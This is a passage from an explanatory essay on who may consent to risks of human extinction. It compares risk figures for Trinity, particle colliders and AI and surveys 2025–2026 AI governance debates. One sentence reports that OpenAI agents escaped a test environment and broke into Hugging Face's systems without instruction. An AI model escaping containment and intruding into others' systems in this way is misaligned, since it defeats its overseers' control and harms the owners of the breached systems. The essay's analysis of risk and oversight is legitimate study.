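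Several prominent people have since given higher figures. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work on neural networks, told the BBC in December 2024 that there was a 10 to 20 per cent chance of AI wiping out humanity within 30 years. In February 2025, Elon Musk, the founder of the AI company xAI, spoke of "only a 20% chance of annihilation". In September 2025, Dario Amodei of Anthropic told an Axios conference that there was a 25 per cent chance of things going "really, really badly". That phrase could include disasters well short of extinction, so his figure isn't directly comparable with the other two.

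These figures are personal judgements, not the results of calculations like the ones for Trinity or the colliders, and the spread from 2 to 90 per cent shows how little the evidence settles. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) compares them with engineers' warnings before the space shuttle *Challenger* exploded in 1986. The engineers had no large statistical trials either, but someone still had to decide whether to launch. The objection to acting on tiny probabilities also does not apply here, because the probabilities that people claim for an AI disaster are far from tiny.

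The possibility that an argument is flawed matters less at these levels, because adding one in a million to a risk of 10 per cent makes no practical difference. It can also lower the estimate, since an argument for a high risk may be mistaken too. Companies have usually justified releasing a system by testing what it can do, without stating a probability of extinction. Häggström notes that OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 described the system as "probably not yet capable" of copying itself and gathering resources on its own, but called for further research. OpenAI released GPT-4 despite this call, and Häggström was struck by how closely the passage resembled the end of the atmospheric ignition report.

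### How the odds compare with natural risk

Humanity has always lived with some risk of extinction from asteroids, volcanoes and other natural causes. In *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019) use how long humans have survived to estimate how large this risk could be. The genus *Homo* has existed for about two million years. At a constant risk of 1 in 870,000 per year, it would have had a 10 per cent chance of lasting that long. A higher risk would make its survival even less likely, so they conclude that the natural risk is probably below 1 in 870,000 per year.

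The bound depends on whose survival one counts. Using only the 200,000 years of *Homo sapiens*, the same method gives 1 in 87,000. The result could also be biased, as with the colliders, because only a species that had survived could do the calculation. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested several models of this effect and found that it usually changes the bound by less than a factor of two. The exception, which they consider implausible, is a model in which intelligent observers always need a fixed, very long time to appear.

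The table shows how many years of natural risk would equal each earlier figure if the natural risk were as high as 1 in 870,000 per year.

| Figure | What it describes | Equivalent natural risk |
|---|---|---|
| 2 in 100 million (Dar and colleagues) | Upper bound for ten years of RHIC | 6 days |
| 1 in a million (Ord and colleagues) | Worked example of a flawed argument | 10 months |
| 3 in a million (Compton, as reported) | Highest risk he would accept | 2.6 years |
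| 1 in 100,000 (Jaffe and colleagues) | Weakest revised bound for ten years of RHIC | 9 years |
| 2 per cent (Aaronson) | Highest risk he might accept for great knowledge | 17,500 years |
| 10 to 20 per cent (Hinton) | Estimate for AI over 30 years | 92,000 to 194,000 years |

The natural risk is probably lower than the bound, so the true equivalent periods are probably longer. If Hinton's higher figure is right, AI could pose as much risk in 30 years as nature has posed in the whole history of our species. The danger from AI would be comparable with Compton's limit only if the AI figures were too high by a factor of thousands.

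The table can't show which risks were worth taking. It mixes limits, upper bounds and estimates, and a risk isn't acceptable merely because nature imposes a larger one. The expected benefits also differed greatly. Fear of a German bomb had driven the atomic project, although Germany surrendered two months before Trinity. The colliders were expected to produce knowledge, and advanced AI might cure diseases or prevent other catastrophes. On an expected-value view, a larger risk requires a proportionally larger benefit. Someone who took this view and shared both Compton's limit and Aaronson's would have to value the answers to humanity's greatest questions about 6,700 times as highly as the atomic bomb.

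## Who may decide to take a risk for all of humanity?

The physicists who assessed the Trinity test and the colliders did not ask the people they might have killed. Häggström contrasts such decisions with that of an imagined taxi driver, whose passenger is riding with two close relatives when a drawbridge ahead starts to rise. The driver asks whether he should try to jump the gap, which would save five minutes but carry a 1 per cent risk of killing everyone in the car. Any sane passenger would say no. Unlike the driver, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had asked few or none of the eight billion people whom Häggström thought the release of GPT-5 might endanger.

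Jumping the gap is against the passenger's interest whether or not the driver asks her first. Someone with 40 years left to live would lose about 146 days of life expectancy to save five minutes. If a different manoeuvre would save an hour at a one-in-a-million risk of death, it would be in her interest, because she can expect to gain more time than she loses, as with the policy that saved each traveller an hour at the same risk. But if the driver could easily have asked her and chose not to, she could still object that he had no right to make this choice for her.

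The example also shows the limits of permission. If one of the relatives is a small child, an adult has to consent for her. The passengers cannot consent for the crew of the ship below. The passengers could also have taken a different taxi, but nobody can avoid a risk to the whole planet by going somewhere else.

### A veto for eight billion people

Doctors need a patient's informed consent before they operate. This rule works because a patient who refuses is deciding mainly about her own body. Hansson, whose argument Häggström takes up, describes a dilemma in applying this rule to large engineering projects. If each person affected can block a project, hardly any will go ahead. If they can't, some people will face risks they never accepted, and Hansson thinks it is wrong to call this informed consent because it "leaves individuals without the right to opt out".

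If everyone could veto a risk to humanity, someone almost certainly would. Even if each of eight billion people had only a one-in-a-billion chance of refusing, the expected number of refusals would be eight, and the chance that nobody refused would be about 1 in 3,000. Häggström accepts that such a rule would have halted the technological progress that made people rich. A veto over a shared project also gives each person power over others. One person could block a medicine that millions need, or demand a fortune for agreeing to it. Hansson's fair exchange of risks does not require everyone's permission, but somebody still has to decide whether an exchange is fair.

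Häggström thinks geoengineering may be the closest analogy in the literature to releasing superhuman AI. In solar geoengineering, aircraft would spray fine particles into the upper atmosphere to reflect sunlight and cool the Earth. The 1991 eruption of Mount Pinatubo cooled it by about half a degree in the same way. Wake Smith and Gernot Wagner estimated in 2018 that the spraying would cost roughly $2.25 billion a year for the first 15 years, so a single government could afford to change the climate for everyone. The cooling might save some people from deadly heat, but the spraying might also shift rainfall and cause farmers elsewhere to lose their crops.

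Giving those farmers a veto would protect them but let the heat kill other people, who never consented to global warming either. No option has everyone's agreement, so a rule that favours doing nothing whenever anyone objects is not neutral. The decision would also constrain later generations, because if they suddenly stopped spraying while greenhouse gas levels were still high, much of the warming that the particles had hidden would arrive within a decade or two.

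A small dispute in Sweden shows how hard it is to say who should have a veto. In 2021, Harvard researchers planned to test a balloon there for a later geoengineering experiment. They called off the flight after the Saami Council, which represents the region's indigenous people, objected, and Harvard ended the project in 2024. The flight would have released no particles and posed little danger, so the council's objection makes sense only as a protest against a step towards a technology that would affect everyone. The council had as good a claim as Harvard to be heard about that technology, but so did farmers in India and Bangladesh, whom neither represented.

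### Majority approval

Häggström rejects the universal veto but asks for democratic consent. He wants elections in which the risks of AI are a central issue and voters are well informed about them. He thinks companies need this consent even if their plans succeed, because advanced AI would transform work and the rest of society. In *Full speed ahead!*, he asks for "consent from a solid majority of the world's population" before anyone builds superintelligence, and criticises Bostrom for not discussing consent.

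The usual objection to majority rule is that a majority can put the danger on other people, as the neighbours of a leaking chemical factory might vote to send in the repairman. This is less of a problem with extinction, since those who vote for the gamble also risk their own lives. But voters still differ in what they could gain or lose. An 80-year-old who hopes for a cure for ageing has much less to lose than her grandchildren, and voters who expect to own shares in the technology have more to gain than those who expect to lose their jobs. A bare majority is also hard to reconcile with Buchak's advice not to take a gamble for strangers if a sizeable minority of people would refuse it. Häggström's "solid majority" partly meets this worry.

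No institution can hold a worldwide vote, and national elections are a poor substitute. Americans make up about 4 per cent of the world's population, so even a unanimous American vote could not consent for the other 96 per cent. Future people cannot vote at all, and on Bostrom's figure of 10^16 future lives, they outnumber people alive today by more than a million to one. Majority approval would still be much better than the approval of a few company boards, because those who want to take the risk would have to explain it to people who would share the danger.

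### What people would have agreed to

A surgeon may operate on an unconscious patient because the patient would presumably agree if he could. Philosophers call this *hypothetical consent*. It is a reasonable basis for action when nobody can ask the patient and waiting would kill him. Neither condition holds for an AI company imposing a risk on people now alive, because it could ask them and wait for an answer. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin objected more generally that a hypothetical contract is no contract at all, not even a weak one.

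Nobody can ask future people for their consent, so it can only be hypothetical. Hypothetical consent is easy to misuse, because the approval of survivors, real or imagined, is no evidence that the odds were acceptable. Suppose a generation takes a 50 per cent risk of extinction to gain a much better world. If the gamble succeeds, later people will probably be glad, especially since they would not have existed without it. If it fails, there will be no later people to object. Every later generation that can judge the gamble will therefore have benefited from it, and this would be just as true if the risk were 99 per cent.

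One could ask instead what people would accept if they did not know whether the gamble would succeed. This removes the bias, but the answer depends on whether never existing counts as a loss to them and on how cautious one assumes they are. Someone who wants to take the risk is likely to assume that future people are bolder. Jonas thought nobody could presume that future humanity would agree to its own non-existence. Imagined agreement is more useful for testing whether the reasons for a risk are good enough than for giving permission to take it.

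### Representatives for the unborn

Parents and guardians make decisions for children, and several governments have tried to give future generations similar representation. Under a 2015 law, Wales has a Future Generations Commissioner, who advises public bodies, reviews how they take account of the long term and makes recommendations. Public bodies must follow these recommendations unless they have a good reason not to or choose another way to meet the same goal. The commissioner cannot block a decision but can influence it. Sophie Howe, the first commissioner, opposed a new motorway near Newport, and in 2019 the Welsh first minister cancelled it, citing its cost and the damage to the environment.

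In 2001, Israel's parliament created a commissioner for future generations, who could delay a bill by asking for time to prepare an opinion on it. When his term ended in 2006, parliament appointed no successor. A general weakness of such posts is that the living can abolish them as soon as they become inconvenient.

Courts can force a government to change its plans. In March 2021, Germany's Federal Constitutional Court found part of the country's 2019 climate law unconstitutional. The law set emissions cuts only up to 2030, and the judges held that it postponed so much of the reduction that it endangered the future freedom of the young people who had brought the case. Parliament soon raised its target for 2030 from 55 to 65 per cent below 1990 levels and moved its date for climate neutrality from 2050 to 2045. The ruling still stands in 2026, although a 2024 reform dropped the binding yearly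 limits for individual sectors of the economy.

The German case helped later generations mainly by protecting people who were already alive. The judges said that the unborn do not yet have fundamental rights, though the constitution gives the state a general duty towards future generations. Relying on the rights of living people works well for climate change, which will affect today's teenagers in middle age. It helps less against a danger that would arise only after everyone now alive had died, since no living person could claim that it threatened their own freedom.

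The United Nations adopted a Declaration on Future Generations in September 2024. Governments promised to take account of the interests of future people and agreed to review their progress at a meeting in the General Assembly session that begins in 2028. The declaration is not legally binding, and it gives nobody the power to stop a dangerous project on behalf of future generations.

Even a powerful representative of future people would have to guess what they want. One representative might oppose advanced AI because it could end humanity, while another might support it because it could protect later generations from other dangers. Future people could not remove the one who was wrong from office. This is a reason to let representatives delay decisions and demand public explanations, rather than letting one official decide for all future people.

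### The most optimistic of ten laboratories

When several groups can each take the same risk, the least worried group usually decides whether it is taken. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg call this the *unilateralist's curse* in a 2016 paper. It can happen even when no one is selfish or careless, because everyone makes mistakes and only one group has to wrongly decide to go ahead.

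Suppose that ten laboratories could each release a new organism, that releasing it would be disastrous, and that each laboratory has a 10 per cent chance of wrongly concluding that it is safe. If only one laboratory could release it, the chance of disaster would be 10 per cent. With ten laboratories judging independently, the chance that at least one releases it is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65 per cent. If they agreed to release it only when at least six of them were in favour, the chance would fall to about 1 in 6,800.

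Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg recommend a "principle of conformity", under which people in this position should be less willing to act alone. They can share their evidence, follow a group decision, or treat the others' restraint as evidence against acting. Suppose three laboratories are each independently right 90 per cent of the time, and the organism was equally likely beforehand to be safe or dangerous. If one laboratory judges it safe and the other two judge it dangerous, it has a 90 per cent chance of being dangerous. The laboratory in favour should therefore doubt its conclusion, even though it is usually right.

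A veto has the opposite fault. If the organism is safe and useful, and each of the ten laboratories has a 10 per cent chance of wrongly thinking it dangerous, a rule of unanimity will block it 65 per cent of the time. This is Hansson's dilemma on a smaller scale. But wrongly releasing an organism can be the more serious mistake, because the laboratories can reconsider a refusal next year but cannot recall an organism that has spread around the world.

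Group decisions are much less reliable when everyone relies on the same evidence. If ten laboratories all use one flawed test, they will make the same mistake, and a vote will not reveal it. The voters may also be unrepresentative. People who think a technology is too dangerous to build tend not to start companies that build it, and some who change their minds leave. In September 2026, for instance, an Anthropic researcher resigned with a warning about the threat AI poses to humanity (Huamani and Chan, 2026, *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, Associated Press). A vote among those who remain would be more optimistic than a vote among everyone who understands the technology.

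### If a rival will do it anyway

Companies and governments often say that holding back would be pointless because a rival would take the same risk. This is true only under fairly special conditions. Suppose two companies can each launch a system with a 10 per cent chance of causing extinction, and that the first company's choice does not affect the second's. The table shows the total risk if the two systems could fail for unrelated reasons (third column) and if there is a single 10 per cent chance that all systems of this kind are deadly (last column).

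| Chance that the rival launches | First company holds back | Both may launch, with separate risks | Both may launch, with one shared risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5% | 14.5% | 10% |
| 80% | 8% | 17.2% | 10% |
| 100% | 10% | 19% | 10% |

Holding back makes a difference unless the rival is certain to launch and the second launch adds no new danger. Even then, holding back may delay the danger and give people time to make the technology safer. Biologists who gave up work on mirror bacteria warned other scientists, though they could have argued that somebody else would build them, and nobody has yet built one.

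A company can make a better argument if it is more careful than its rival. Suppose its own launch carries a 5 per cent risk, the rival's carries 20 per cent, and whoever launches first prevents the other from launching. Launching then reduces the total risk if the rival would have more than a 25 per cent chance of launching were the company to hold back. But if both launch, the total risk is 24 per cent, compared with 20 per cent if only the rival does. The argument therefore depends on the careful company's launch replacing the rival's, and most companies that release a product cannot stop competitors from releasing their own.

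Going ahead can also make rivals hurry. Dario Amodei of Anthropic says his company aims for a "Race to the Top", in which its good practices spread to competitors that want to recruit the same people. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) stresses that this does not mean rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI, but admits that being ahead "also accelerates the field". In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) replies that the strategy leads others to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better safety practices. If so, the policy creates part of the danger from rivals that is supposed to justify it.

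The rival in these arguments is often China. Amodei thinks democracies must not let authoritarian states build powerful AI first. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but finds the danger of a Chinese lead "more asserted than demonstrated". He also asks why anyone should assume the United States would still control an AI powerful enough to make every other source of national strength irrelevant. This is a serious difficulty, because winning the race protects people from a rival's misuse of AI only if the winner can control what it has built.

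Some people think that a rival's conduct is irrelevant even when it has been predicted correctly. Bernard Williams imagined a chemist, George, who can take a job developing weapons or leave it to someone who would pursue the work with more enthusiasm. Williams thought George could have good reason to refuse, since he is responsible for his own actions in a way that he is not for the other man's. Likewise, a hired killer cannot excuse a murder by showing that the client would otherwise have hired someone else. This argument is convincing for someone deciding whether to take part, but less so for a government that could save millions of lives by joining the work and making it much safer.

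When rivals would all be safer if they all held back, the sensible response is to look for an agreement. In *Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 statement, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies wrote that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop ways to control the pace of automated AI research. Amodei compares a limit on the speed of AI progress to Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles while leaving each country with a deterrent. He also proposes that outside evaluators work inside the companies with the same kind of access as employees, which would help each company check whether its rivals were keeping their promises.

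### The dispute over advanced AI

In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks, published a Statement on Superintelligence. Its signatories called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is "strong public buy-in" and broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely. This resembles Häggström's demand for democratic consent, but it would make consent a condition for lifting a ban. The statement does not specify how to measure public support. According to the newsletter The Deep View, it had nearly 90,000 signatures within weeks, which shows that many people care about the issue but does not replace a vote.

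Company leaders moved part of the way towards this position in 2026. In July, AI agents at OpenAI escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, without anyone telling them to. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, reported that on 12 September the four biggest AI laboratories all endorsed slower development. None proposed stopping. Altman said that progress would remain rapid but should be slower than it could be, and that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness". He clearly rejected the argument from rivals, but what this means in practice depends on what he counts as reckless.

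Critics asked why these companies should set the pace. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, objected that a few powerful laboratories in one country would write the rules for everyone. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Dave Karpf pointed out that Anthropic, whose chief executive was calling for the slowdown, was winning the race at the time. A company in the lead may sincerely want everyone to slow down and still benefit from it. Sandra Wachter of the Oxford Internet Institute thought the necessary cooperation between companies and governments was "highly unrealistic" at present, and suggested that governments hold companies responsible for the risks or limit their access to electricity and water.

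An agreement to slow down may also be illegal. AI users in Florida and California sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX and Google that September, claiming the companies had restrained competition by publicly agreeing to "pace the frontier", according to Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'*. Competition law normally protects customers from companies that agree to offer them less. It is poorly suited to a product that might kill people who never bought it, which is why Amodei wants the government to support some kinds of coordination.

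The American government's answer so far is a voluntary agreement. On 29 September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump called "morally binding". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) says that the accord provides for outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards, and mentions possible laws later. Amodei called it only "a start". The accord gives outsiders a chance to examine the companies' decisions, but the companies still make them.

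On 12 November 2026, four non-profit organisations sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business in San Francisco to stop them from developing or deploying new AI models. Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI argue that the companies violate a Californian law against unfair competition by putting public health at risk and interfering with other people's computers and other property (Swenson, 2026, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*). They complain that no other industry may treat its development of unsafe products "as inevitable".

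Much of the plaintiffs' evidence comes from the companies' leaders, including Amodei's estimate of a 25 per cent chance that things go very badly. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) also cites a document that Anthropic filed for its planned sale of shares. The plaintiffs say the company warned in that document that a catastrophic AI incident might be too large for the whole insurance industry to cover. If that is right, the companies cannot justify the risk by promising to compensate the victims.

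The case shows that the law deals awkwardly with a risk to everyone. A private plaintiff under this law must have lost money or property, so the organisations say that the companies' models have forced them to divert resources from other work. Future generations are not among the plaintiffs. A Californian judge would also be deciding for people all over the world, and could stop these five companies but not their foreign rivals. But the companies are already making such a decision, and a judge at least has no financial interest in it and must give reasons in public. The companies did not immediately comment on the suit. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) reported the next day that no court had ruled on the claims and no company had filed a response.

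Amodei's second essay, from the same month, gives his reasons for rejecting such a halt, though it is not a reply to the suit. He calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states might build AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes people can build it safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that AI could not be built safely. He proposes laws that would require risk assessments, testing and embedded evaluators, and limit both the overall pace of development and how fast AI systems improve themselves. Mowshowitz supports some of these measures but objects that Amodei gives no argument for his claim that careful work can make the risk very small. That disagreement affects who should decide, because Anthropic's promise to stop leaves the company to judge whether its own product is safe.

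On 30 November, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, and warned that AI might soon begin to improve itself without human direction. According to his office, Britain will use its 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses. The G20 includes both the United States and China, so an agreement there could deal with the problem of rivals better than a Californian court or an American accord. The agreement would still need a way to check that countries comply, and someone would have to decide how much risk is compatible with human control. In early December, Burnham indicated that these international principles should come before the British AI law that a parliamentary committee had asked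 for in September.
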